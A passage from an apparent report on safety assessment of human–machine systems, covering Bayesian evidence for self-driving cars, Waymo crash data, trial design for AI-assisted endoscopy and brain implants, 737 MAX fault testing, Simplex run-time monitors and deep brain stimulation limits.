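Prior knowledge shortens the trial only if the assessor is more than about 56% confident that the system meets the goal. At 95%, the formula requires no trial, because the assessor already claims the confidence that the trial was meant to provide. The figures near the top of the table are very sensitive to prior confidence, which is hard to judge precisely. Lowering it from 90% to 80% more than doubles the length of the trial.

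The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. If the assessor's only prior knowledge concerns a goal of 1 in 10,000, no amount of harm-free use will establish a rate of 1 in 20,000. The assessor has given no reason to think the system is better than its goal, and under the least favourable prior it is no better.

Zhao and colleagues developed their examples for self-driving cars, in response to a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation. RAND used the classical method, which gives the 3/p rule. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident of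 that, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The required mileage grows much faster once deaths occur during testing. Another RAND example aims to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, over which 43 deaths would be expected if the car only just met the target. With 43 deaths and 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles.

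### Carrying evidence over to a new version

An extension of the method covers updates. Suppose an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the limit. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

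By the same formula, the implant would need about 240 more user-years of testing if its maker were already 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and about 2,190 if the maker were 80% confident. A maker whose decoder retrains every day could never test each day's version this way. It would need strong evidence that the retraining procedure does not make the system less safe, covering both the program and the user's reaction to each change.

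### What could justify the prior

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults over long use. They also suggest adding a simple safety mechanism that is separate from the parts that learn, so that engineers can verify the mechanism by conventional methods. Successful simulation can add some confidence.

For implants, the historical record is much too small to support 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, showing that even one earlier implant had met that rate would take about 30,000 harm-free user-years. BrainGate's first 14 participants contributed 33 user-years and had six serious device-related events. Newer surgery and hardware may be much safer, but the maker would have to explain which risks the changes had removed.

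It seems more realistic to set a separate prior for each kind of harm. A circuit that blocks excessive current, whatever the decoder or user does, could justify high confidence that the stimulator will not injure tissue in that way, but it would not be evidence about dependence or lost skill. For those harms, the prior has to come from data on people, such as long-term users of a similar device who have regularly done the task with the machine off. Professional experience is weaker evidence, since the Polish endoscopists may have lost some unaided skill within months despite decades of practice.

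The assessor also has to include the person when estimating how well a safety mechanism works. In a Level 2 car, the driver is one of the safety mechanisms. Test companies record disengagements, the occasions when a human takes over from the automation. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a fall in disengagements as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes a danger passes by luck without the driver or the car noticing it. The driver may also become less able or less willing to step in as the car improves. A fall in disengagements could therefore come from better automation or from less attentive supervision.

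### How much detail the records need

Accurate records can still omit details that change the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They compared records that give the type of each failure with records that only count failures.

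When no failures occur, an assessor who records each failure's type reaches the same conclusion as one who only counts failures. After one failure, their conclusions differ. In one example, the monitor fails just as an assessor has reached 95% confidence. Depending on the earlier record and the prior, an assessor who takes account of the failure's type may need about a thousand times as much further failure-free operation to restore that confidence as one who only counts failures. In some cases, no finite amount is enough.

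This happens because a good monitor might almost never make a particular kind of error. If the assessor cannot rule that out, seeing the error once is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the record shows one failure but not its type, this evidence is lost and the result looks safer than it should. Salako and Muhammad stress that the conservative method is conservative only about the information it is given. They advise an assessor who doesn't know the types to calculate the result for every possible combination and use the worst.

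The same problem could affect records from a Level 2 car. An entry such as "driver took over" may mean that the car missed a lorry or that the driver misunderstood a warning, and these have different implications for how safe the car and driver will be together next year. To tell which happened, the maker needs a record of what the car detected and what the driver was doing, and someone has to judge what would have happened without the takeover. Salako and Muhammad point out that this judgement is uncertain because the takeover changes what happens next.

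They also examined the assumption that successive results are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about this, a growing run of successes first raises confidence and eventually lowers it towards zero. An unreliable system can have a very long run of successes if it stays in easy conditions, so at some point the run becomes better evidence of easy conditions than of a good system. A driver who uses the automation only on a familiar road in good weather could produce such a run. Salako and Muhammad limit their main results to periods without major software updates or changes in the surroundings, and drift in a person's behaviour would require a similar limit.

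### Simulation and accelerated testing

If testing at the pace of real use would take too long, a tester can try supplying inputs faster. Butler and Finelli calculated when this works. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives an input a day, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They saw little use for this method in flight controls, which handle many inputs a second. It could suit an implant's emergency cut-off, if the cut-off rarely has to act and engineers can quickly check whether it acted correctly.

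Simulation can produce driving miles much faster than road testing. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates ordinary traffic, including dangerous events the tester did not plan. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving program Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same program in simulation and on a track. It crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles and performed adequately in only 6 of 14 driving skills. The tests also revealed several previously unknown unsafe situations.

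These tests easily showed that the program was not ready for the road. Showing that a program is safe is harder, because the simulation must include every important source of crashes. The TeraSim test gave the program perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so it could not reveal crashes caused by failing to detect them.

Testers can also make rare dangers more common in a simulation and then give each resulting crash less weight in the estimate. If a stopped lorry in fog appears 1,000 times as often as on real roads, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This works well for a machine, provided the testers know how common the danger really is. With a human supervisor, the method changes the behaviour the testers are trying to measure, because a driver who meets a stopped lorry every few minutes will probably stay alert.

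A tester could also simulate the person, but this would require a model of how people change over years of use, and the co-adaptation experiments have not produced one. Running such a model for a million simulated years would reduce the random error in the result but would not correct any mistake in the model about how people learn.

### Where testing is enough

Testing is still useful for ordinary targets. If the limit is one minor skin infection per ten user-years, 30 volunteers can complete the necessary 30 harm-free user-years in one year. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about farm and industrial vehicles that work in restricted areas, where less strict targets make the required amount of testing feasible. Large fleets help even more, and driverless cars are now the best example.

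Harms that are common among human drivers could be measured early. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 7.14 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars with human driving in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 0.41 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, and human drivers had 2.80. Waymo therefore had about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

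The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The larger mileage also let the researchers compare eleven types of crash, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

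An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter definition of a crash. It excluded incidents so minor that a human driver would probably not have reported them to the police. The IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while the rate in Austin was 4% higher, though on a small sample. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites insurance data showing 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

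By December 2025, Waymo had recorded 170.7 million driverless miles, with about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with the 38 expected from its human benchmark. EVwire reports a total of more than 220 million miles by March 2026. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers is possible, but a difference this large would remain even if the benchmark were quite inaccurate.

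Deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion on their own. The March total was below the 275 million miles that would be needed, by RAND's calculation, even if nobody had died. The miles also come from several software versions. Most were driven in commercial service, so someone had to decide the cars were safe enough to carry passengers before most of this evidence existed.

Waymo's cars are easier to assess than a supervised system because the passenger has no part in the driving, so a passenger's boredom or overconfidence does not affect how the car drives. Cars running the same software also drive almost identically, so the company can combine their miles, and it knows when it changes the software. Other road users may gradually adapt to the cars, but the company controls or records most of what determines the crash rate.

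Each Level 2 car has a different human supervisor, and these drivers' habits change at different rates. The Waymo results are therefore weak evidence about the safety of supervised cars. A million Level 2 cars would accumulate 3,000 user-years in just over a day. But it would take five years to collect any data from drivers with five years' experience of the system, and by then the maker would probably have replaced the software.

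## Designing trials that follow the person and the machine together

A trial before release is usually too small to set an upper limit on how often a rare harm happens, but it can measure changes in people that make the harm more likely. A trial with a few hundred drivers could show whether people take longer to notice a fault after six months of using driving automation, even if none of them crashes.

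Researchers have no standard way to run such a trial. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) describes "little-to-no consensus" on how to test systems in which people oversee AI. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

### Measure the person alone first

The tester should measure a person's unaided skill before they first use the machine, because later scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. An endoscopist's baseline is their detection rate without the program, and an implant user's is how well they communicate by other means.

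A doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of patients over the long run could easily find them in anywhere from 19% to 37% of a particular 100 examinations by chance. A baseline of 100 examinations per doctor can therefore help show a change in a group's average, but not a six-point fall in one doctor's rate. Testing everyone on the same recorded videos removes the differences between patients, but a doctor watching a video does not have to steer the camera or decide how long to look.

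If a trial recruits only the best performers, their scores will probably fall even when their skill doesn't change. Taking two baselines a few months apart helps, because much of that fall will happen between the two. For trainees, whose skill should be rising, the trial needs to test whether they learn as much as trainees who never use the machine.

### Introduce the machine at different times

If every clinic starts using a program on the same day, the tester can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that changes at about that time. Poland suspended its screening programme just as its endoscopists were getting used to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the endoscopists' results.

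Staggered starts deal with much of this problem. Suppose 24 clinics spend three months without the program, and then every three months six more, chosen at random, start using it. In month 8, twelve clinics have the program and twelve do not. A national change in screening would affect both groups, so the tester can compare unaided detection between them.

This comparison ends in month 13, when the last six clinics start. By then the first six have used the program for only nine months. Effects that take longer to appear will have no comparison group unless some clinics wait longer or never start. But if the machine works, people who wait go without its benefits. A long, randomly assigned delay would be hard to justify for someone with ALS, who may lose their remaining speech in the meantime.

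Pedersen and colleagues compared each Norwegian doctor's results before, during and after AI, but the mix of patients changed between phases. Among the less experienced doctors' patients, the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% in the first phase to 15% in the last. These doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 19% of patients with the disease, compared with 33% of patients examined because of symptoms. Their raw detection rate could therefore have risen even if they had learned nothing. The researchers adjusted for the reason for each examination, but adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

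### Measure the pair repeatedly in ordinary use

Once people have the machine, the tester should measure the joint performance of person and machine at regular intervals, during normal work and at the usual pace. These measurements show whether performance is improving, declining or stabilising.

Few studies follow the person and the machine together. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only 11 observed people and AI beyond a single episode. Seven described adaptation by both sides, and in 23 neither side adapted. Sensing studies mostly measured how well a machine estimated a person's state, and intervention studies measured single decisions. According to the review, "almost nothing" measured whether adaptation improved joint performance over time.

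The review chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these counts don't give exact shares for the whole field. Still, a review about adaptation should have been more likely than most to find long studies. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend observing the same partners repeatedly and comparing their joint performance each time with that of whichever partner does better alone. They also want studies to track over time how appropriately people rely on the machine, instead of measuring it once at the end.

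Joint performance can mislead because a change in one part can hide a change in the other. An improved program can make up for a doctor who has become less attentive, and a decoder that retrains often can make it impossible to tell whether its user is learning.

### A trial that followed both learners

A training study for the Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology, kept the user's learning partly separate from the machine's. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* (Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022) followed a 30-year-old man with severe weakness in his arms and legs. He steered a virtual car by imagining moving both hands or both feet, while electrodes on his scalp recorded his brain activity. He trained for about eight months in total, with a one-year break, and won gold at the 2019 and 2020 competitions.

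The team retrained the decoder four times in the first two months and then left it unchanged from 9 July 2019 until October 2020. The participant's average race time fell from 243 seconds in his first 15 races to 210 in his last 15 of 2019. After the year off, he did about as well as before with the same decoder. He averaged 174 seconds over his last 15 races of 2020.

Any lasting improvement while the decoder stayed fixed probably came from the man, either because he produced clearer signals or because he got better at the game. The overall gains are harder to attribute because the decoder also changed. The team was retraining it during part of the fall to 210 seconds, and updated it again during the fall to 174, shortly before the 2020 competition.

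The study had one participant and no control group. Tortora and colleagues suggest the other teams as a rough comparison, because those teams retrained their decoders more often and most reported worse performance in competition. But the participant was also a Paralympic swimmer used to competing, which could explain some of the difference.

The timing of the updates also makes their effect hard to judge. The team retrained the decoder when at least two of three signs appeared: a change in the man's brain signals, accuracy below 75%, or his report that control had become difficult. Performance often recovers on its own after a bad week, so an update made then will tend to look useful even if it did nothing. A trial could avoid this by retraining on fixed dates, or by tossing a coin each time a new decoder is ready to decide whether the user gets it now or a week later.

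Measurements of brain activity also left it unclear how much he had learned. By one measure, his signals returned to roughly their original pattern during the break, but by another, the change in the frequency band he had trained persisted. He maintained his race times, so testers should check performance before treating a change in brain signals as a change in skill.

### Use small random changes to separate the two kinds of learning

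Waggoner showed that ordinary recordings may not reveal how a person is learning, and suggested adding small random changes to the decoder. The example of the cursor that lands to one side of its target shows how this would work.

Suppose the decoder randomly shifts the landing point 5 mm left or right on every attempt, and the user then corrects a fraction a of the error they see. Their next aim will on average be 10a mm further to the right after a left shift than after a right shift. If the difference is 6 mm, then a = 0.6. Engineers know each shift, so they can subtract it before the decoder learns from the attempt. Habit, tiredness and changes in the electrodes also affect the user's aim, but they average out because they are unrelated to the random direction of the shift.

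The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the nudge. If the user's aim varies by about 10 mm between attempts for other reasons, estimating a with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 attempts with 5 mm nudges. Using 10 mm nudges reduces this to 400, but the user is more likely to notice them. By repeating the measurement every few months, a tester could see whether a was approaching the value at which the pair becomes unstable.

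Random nudges can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. A user who notices them may decide the device is unreliable and stop correcting small errors. People may also respond differently to an error that disappears on the next attempt than to one that persists.

There are also ethical limits, especially for patients who depend on the device. A cursor that moves 5 mm too far in a practice task does no harm, but a random change to a speech decoder could make someone appear to say something they did not mean. The nudges should therefore stay in practice sessions and out of private conversations, medical decisions, calls for help and wheelchair control. They should be no larger than the errors the user meets on an ordinary day, and the user should be able to stop them at once.

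Researchers can keep the timing of each nudge secret, but they must tell the user in advance that nudges will happen. Consent is also difficult when the research team maintains the user's only good means of communication, because the user may worry that refusing will annoy the people they depend on. The team should promise that refusal will not affect access to the device or its support, and someone outside the team should ask for consent. If the test needs nudges that are too large or too frequent to be acceptable, the tester must settle for a less certain estimate of how the person learns.

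### Switch the machine off at planned intervals

A switch-off test repeats the baseline measurement with the machine turned off, after the person has come to rely on it. It can show that the person has lost skill even when the joint score is good. The tester should choose the switch-off sessions at random, because staff who choose them may switch a program off for easy patients or on quiet days.

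How long the machine stays off determines what a trial measures. Turning it off for a single day tests how people cope with an unexpected failure, while turning it off for several months tests whether they can recover their skill. The Polish and Norwegian studies of endoscopists differed in this way. A trial should include both tests if both situations could occur in practice.

People may try harder when they know someone is testing them without the machine. Frequent tests also give them practice, so participants may keep skills that ordinary users will lose. A trial can check for this practice effect by testing most participants every three months and a randomly chosen group only at the beginning and end. If the second group does worse at the end, the regular tests probably helped preserve the skill. Regular unaided practice might then be worth keeping after release.

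If someone speaks through an implant, a test that switches it off should be short, with another means of communication ready and a carer present. The tester would learn less from 20 minutes than from a week, but a week without speech is too much to ask for the sake of a measurement.

### Insert safe, rare faults

A switch-off test shows what people can do when they know the machine is not helping, while inserting a fault shows whether they notice that something is wrong. In a driving simulator, for example, the automation could fail to detect a stopped lorry. In a test of a polyp-marking system, testers could hide a mark from one doctor while a second doctor watches the original output and speaks up before the first moves on.

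The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a test reproduces only part of a fault. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so a false reading could trigger it in normal flight. False readings preceded two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

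Boeing had classified an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In doing so, it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise the problem and respond correctly. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

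Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers made the horizontal part of the tail move as MCAS would have moved it, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause this. In flight, the same reading also set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots in the simulator had one fairly clear problem, while the airline crews had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first.

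Three crews met the fault in service. Each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew, on the flight before the Indonesian crash, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. The crew of the flight that crashed the next day repeatedly countered the software as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The NTSB stressed that its report on Boeing's assumptions did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

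Boeing had some evidence of slow responses before the crashes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". The committee's majority staff concluded that Boeing had withheld this result from the FAA, and that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed time as three seconds.

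The assumption about pilots was only one cause. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the decision to make MCAS rely on a single sensor (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). But the assumption affected the approval process because a more serious hazard classification would have brought stricter safety requirements. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later recommended assessing every design change for its effect on the whole aircraft, counting the flight and maintenance crews as part of it (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The panel also called for updated guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures.

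A tester should therefore insert the cause of a fault and let all its effects follow. Participants should resemble ordinary users, including in what they know about the machine. The House committee found that most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The results should also include the slowest responses, because a few people may take ten seconds even when the average is three.

Inserting faults too often can give misleading results, because people start to expect them. Each person's first fault is the most informative, so adding participants is more useful than adding faults per participant. Even if 60 drivers all respond in time to their first fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar drivers who would fail to do so is about 5%. Testers can also randomly assign people to face a fault weekly, monthly or only once. If responses get slower as faults get rarer,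 the trial has probably overestimated how well people will respond in ordinary use, where faults are even rarer.

### Follow people who stop

Some participants will stop using the machine because it tires them, frightens them or does not help. The tester should ask them why they stopped, and should keep measuring their unaided skill and recording harms. Otherwise the results will increasingly describe only the people the machine suits. This may have happened with PRIMA retinal chips, because three-year results on benefit were missing for more than half of the people who had them.

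Following people who stop using the machine can also show whether lost skill returns. But people who choose to stop may differ from those whose machine is taken away, so recovery in one group may not predict recovery in the other. Pedersen and colleagues avoided this problem by removing AI from everyone, but they analysed only the 13 doctors who took part in all three phases, which excludes any who left early.

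Participants should agree at the start to a short yearly check even if they stop, and should be free to change their minds. An implant trial also needs money set aside for these checks, because the hardware still poses risks after the user switches it off.

### Calculate how many examinations the trial needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall in unaided adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, about the size of the fall in Poland. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no change. For two equal groups of independent examinations, each group needs

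n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.28 and p₂ = 0.22, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.3732 / 0.0036, or about 810 examinations per group.

Examinations by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors find more adenomas than others. To allow for this, the tester multiplies the sample size n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how similar one doctor's results are to each other. *The impact of a training programme incorporating the conceptual framework*, a study of health workers in Rwanda, used the same formula.

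The value of ρ matters a great deal. *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate*, a randomised trial of online training, assumed a ρ of 0.005 for a different type of polyp. The Norwegian data suggest that ρ can be larger. Before AI was introduced, the six experienced doctors' detection rates ranged from 12% to 37%, which gives a ρ of about 0.03 by a standard estimate. Six doctors are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and some of the spread may come from differences between their patients.

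| Examinations per doctor | Doctors per group if ρ = 0.005 | Doctors per group if ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 64 |
| 100 | 13 | 33 |
| 400 | 7 | 27 |

If ρ is 0.03, a trial with fewer than 25 doctors per group can't reach 80% power however many examinations each doctor does. Recruiting more doctors helps much more than collecting more data from the same ones. A trial also has to allow for dropouts. The online training trial needed 38 endoscopists per group, but its target was 48 in case a fifth of them left.

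Comparing the same doctors before and after they start using AI usually requires fewer doctors, because stable differences between them cancel out. The number needed then depends on how much the changes vary from doctor to doctor. In Norway, the experienced doctors' changes between the first and last phases ranged from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4, although the doctor with the largest rise did only 47 examinations in the last phase.

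The formula can also be used to check a published trial. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the formula, detecting that rise takes about 1,370 per phase, so the plan was large enough only with the two groups combined, yet the main results were for each group separately. The experienced doctors actually did more than 1,000 examinations in each phase, which would probably have been enough to detect a six-point fall if they had all changed in a similar way. A smaller fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

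### Choose the length from the slowest change that matters

The tester should list the changes that could make the safety claim false, estimate how long each takes, and plan the trial around the slowest. Drivers may start checking less within weeks, while a doctor's skill may take years to fade.

Suppose unaided detection will eventually fall by six points, and the fall after t years is

6(1 − e^(−t)).

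About 63% of the fall happens in the first year and 95% within three years. The table shows how many independent examinations per group a trial of each length would need to detect the fall that has occurred by the end of the trial.

| Length of use before the test | Fall so far | Examinations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 points | 17,700 |
| 1 year | 3.8 points | 2,100 |
| 3 years | 5.7 points | 900 |

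A short trial would therefore need almost 20 times as many examinations as a long one, and it still wouldn't show how large the fall would eventually be. If the time scale were two years instead of one, the trial would need to last six years by the same reasoning. The tester rarely knows the time scale beforehand, but can estimate it from similar machines and extend the trial if the last two measurements still differ by more than chance would explain. Even then, the trial could miss a delayed change, such as an electrode coating that fails in year five.

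Some changes take longer than any trial a maker could finish before release. If people have already used the machine or a close predecessor for years, the tester can follow several groups at once. One group could cover years 0 to 4 of use, another years 3 to 7 and a third years 6 to 10, so that four years of testing cover ten years of use. The groups should give similar results in the years where they overlap. If they don't, differences between the users or the versions of the machine are probably distorting the results. People who are still using the machine after six years are likely to be those it suits best, so the tester also needs to find the ones who stopped.

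Nobody has six years of experience with a new kind of implant. The tester can look for early signs of a slow change, such as doctors spending less time inspecting the bowel or a stimulator needing more current each year. An early sign is useful only if earlier studies have linked it to the later harm, and for most of these systems nobody has done those studies. Where those studies are missing, the maker should limit the safety claim to the years the trial covered and keep following the participants after release.

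## Limiting what the machine can do and keeping it removable

Engineers can limit the damage from mistakes that a person and a machine make together, even when nobody can predict how the two will behave after ten years. An enforced limit is a bound that a separate, simpler mechanism places on the machine's output, whatever the machine has learned. For example, a powered wheelchair steered by a brain implant might have a mechanism that brakes before the chair reaches a wall. The mechanism works the same way whether the decoder has drifted, the user is tired, or both have adapted in ways that make steering worse.

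Such a mechanism can also protect people from their own failures. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, on which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor's three radio calls. An automatic system that needed no response from him then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

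### A complex controller and a simple monitor

Engineers often build this kind of protection with the Simplex architecture. A complex controller does the everyday work and may include a program that learns. A monitor checks its commands against a limit, and a fallback controller takes over when a command would break that limit. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they ran. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and aircraft electronics among the architecture's uses. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the operating range of that simpler design.

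In the wheelchair, suppose the decoder proposes a speed v every fifth of a second (τ = 0.2 s). The monitor measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle. It then calculates what would happen if the chair obeyed the decoder for one interval and braked from then on at a fixed rate a. It passes the command to the motors only if

d − vτ ≥ v²/(2a).

If the check fails, the fallback controller brakes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same kind of check, in which the complex controller runs for one interval and the safety controller then takes over.

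At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the chair must be at least 1.43 metres from the wall to stop in time. A chair one metre away at that speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop before the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying the rule. The monitor keeps the chair in the smaller set by letting a command through only if the chair can still stop in time after obeying it. A chair that starts in that set will never hit a stationary wall, whatever the decoder proposes.

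### Why engineers can verify the simple parts

The argument about the wheelchair uses four quantities and a line of algebra, so an engineer can check it for every distance and speed the chair can reach. The fallback controller only brakes, and *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) notes that engineers can test such simple controllers exhaustively.

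This is not possible with a learned decoder. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component's specification is its training examples, which can never cover every possible input. Engineers also have no precise way to write down a requirement such as "there is a car in this image", so they must rely mainly on testing.

The proof for the wheelchair does not depend on how the decoder works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when the decoder retrains. Hobbs and colleagues claim this advantage for such systems in general. Adding a second copy of the decoder would help much less, because both copies could make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or types of sensor instead.

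The fallback controller doesn't have to be proven safe beforehand if something else checks it during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In one of their case studies, neural networks avoided collisions between groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

These guarantees hold only while their assumptions are true. If the wheelchair is on a wet ramp and brakes half as well, it needs 2.55 metres to stop, and a monitor that still allows only 1.43 metres will trigger braking too late to prevent a crash. The monitor and fallback must also run in every control cycle, so a fault that freezes a shared computer could disable them. *S3A* describes a version that runs them on a separate processor.

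The monitor must also detect the danger. If only a learned vision program can recognise stairs, the monitor can be no more reliable than that program. It can also be hard to work out which errors are dangerous. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, which may do no harm. Finding the combinations of error and situation that cause harm can take many computationally intensive simulations. Hobbs and colleagues regard run-time protection as a supplement to some existing confidence in the main controller, so it does not justify using an untested one.

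### A limit on brain stimulation

Electrical limits avoid many of these problems, because a stimulator controls its own current and does not have to recognise anything. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a device in the body sends pulses through them. Its main use is treating Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Too much charge can damage the tissue around an electrode.

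The charge in a pulse is its current multiplied by its length, so a 3 mA pulse lasting 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs. Over a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, that is 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre. *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation* (Kuncel and Grill, 2004) gives the manufacturer's recommended limit as 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, ten times as much. A circuit that enforced this limit would block pulses of this length above 30 mA. Engineers could test the circuit over its whole range, and it would work however badly the program controlling the stimulation had gone wrong.

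The exact limit is uncertain. Kuncel and Grill call it a "liberal estimate", partly because the experiments behind it used lower pulse frequencies than deep brain stimulation does. Charge also spreads unevenly over the contact. In their model, about a quarter of the contact's surface carried more than the average. Studies of patients' brains after death found little damage, but those patients had received much less than the limit. *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model*, however, describes the same figure as conservative.

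Another common guide is the Shannon equation, which *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* gives as

log D = k − log Q,

where Q is the charge per pulse, D is the charge per square centimetre and k is between 1.5 and 2.0. For a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, this puts the limit between 23 and 41 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The equation comes from flat platinum discs on the brain's surface, so it may not suit other electrodes. But the 3 mA pulse is well below the limit on any of these estimates.

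### What the tissue limit leaves out

Stimulation can be harmless to tissue and still change how someone behaves. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. He became impulsive and felt "hyper" after his doctors moved the left-side stimulation to a lower contact, at 2.5 volts with 60-microsecond pulses. If the resistance is 500 ohms, as Kuncel and Grill assume, each pulse delivered 5 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a sixth of the tissue limit.

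His symptoms improved when the doctors switched back to the next contact up, at 2.6 volts. The charge density there was slightly higher, so the strength of the pulse does not explain the difference. The doctors had changed the right side too, but a later filmed test suggested that the lower contact on the left was the cause. When they switched it on, he at once felt ecstatic, paced around the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. While living at home on similar settings, he had grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He said he both wanted and did not want to do such things.

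Coutinho and colleagues estimate that this side effect occurs in roughly 4–15% of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the same brain region. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, includes patients who gambled or drove dangerously. The tissue limit is worth enforcing, but meeting it provides no evidence about these harms.

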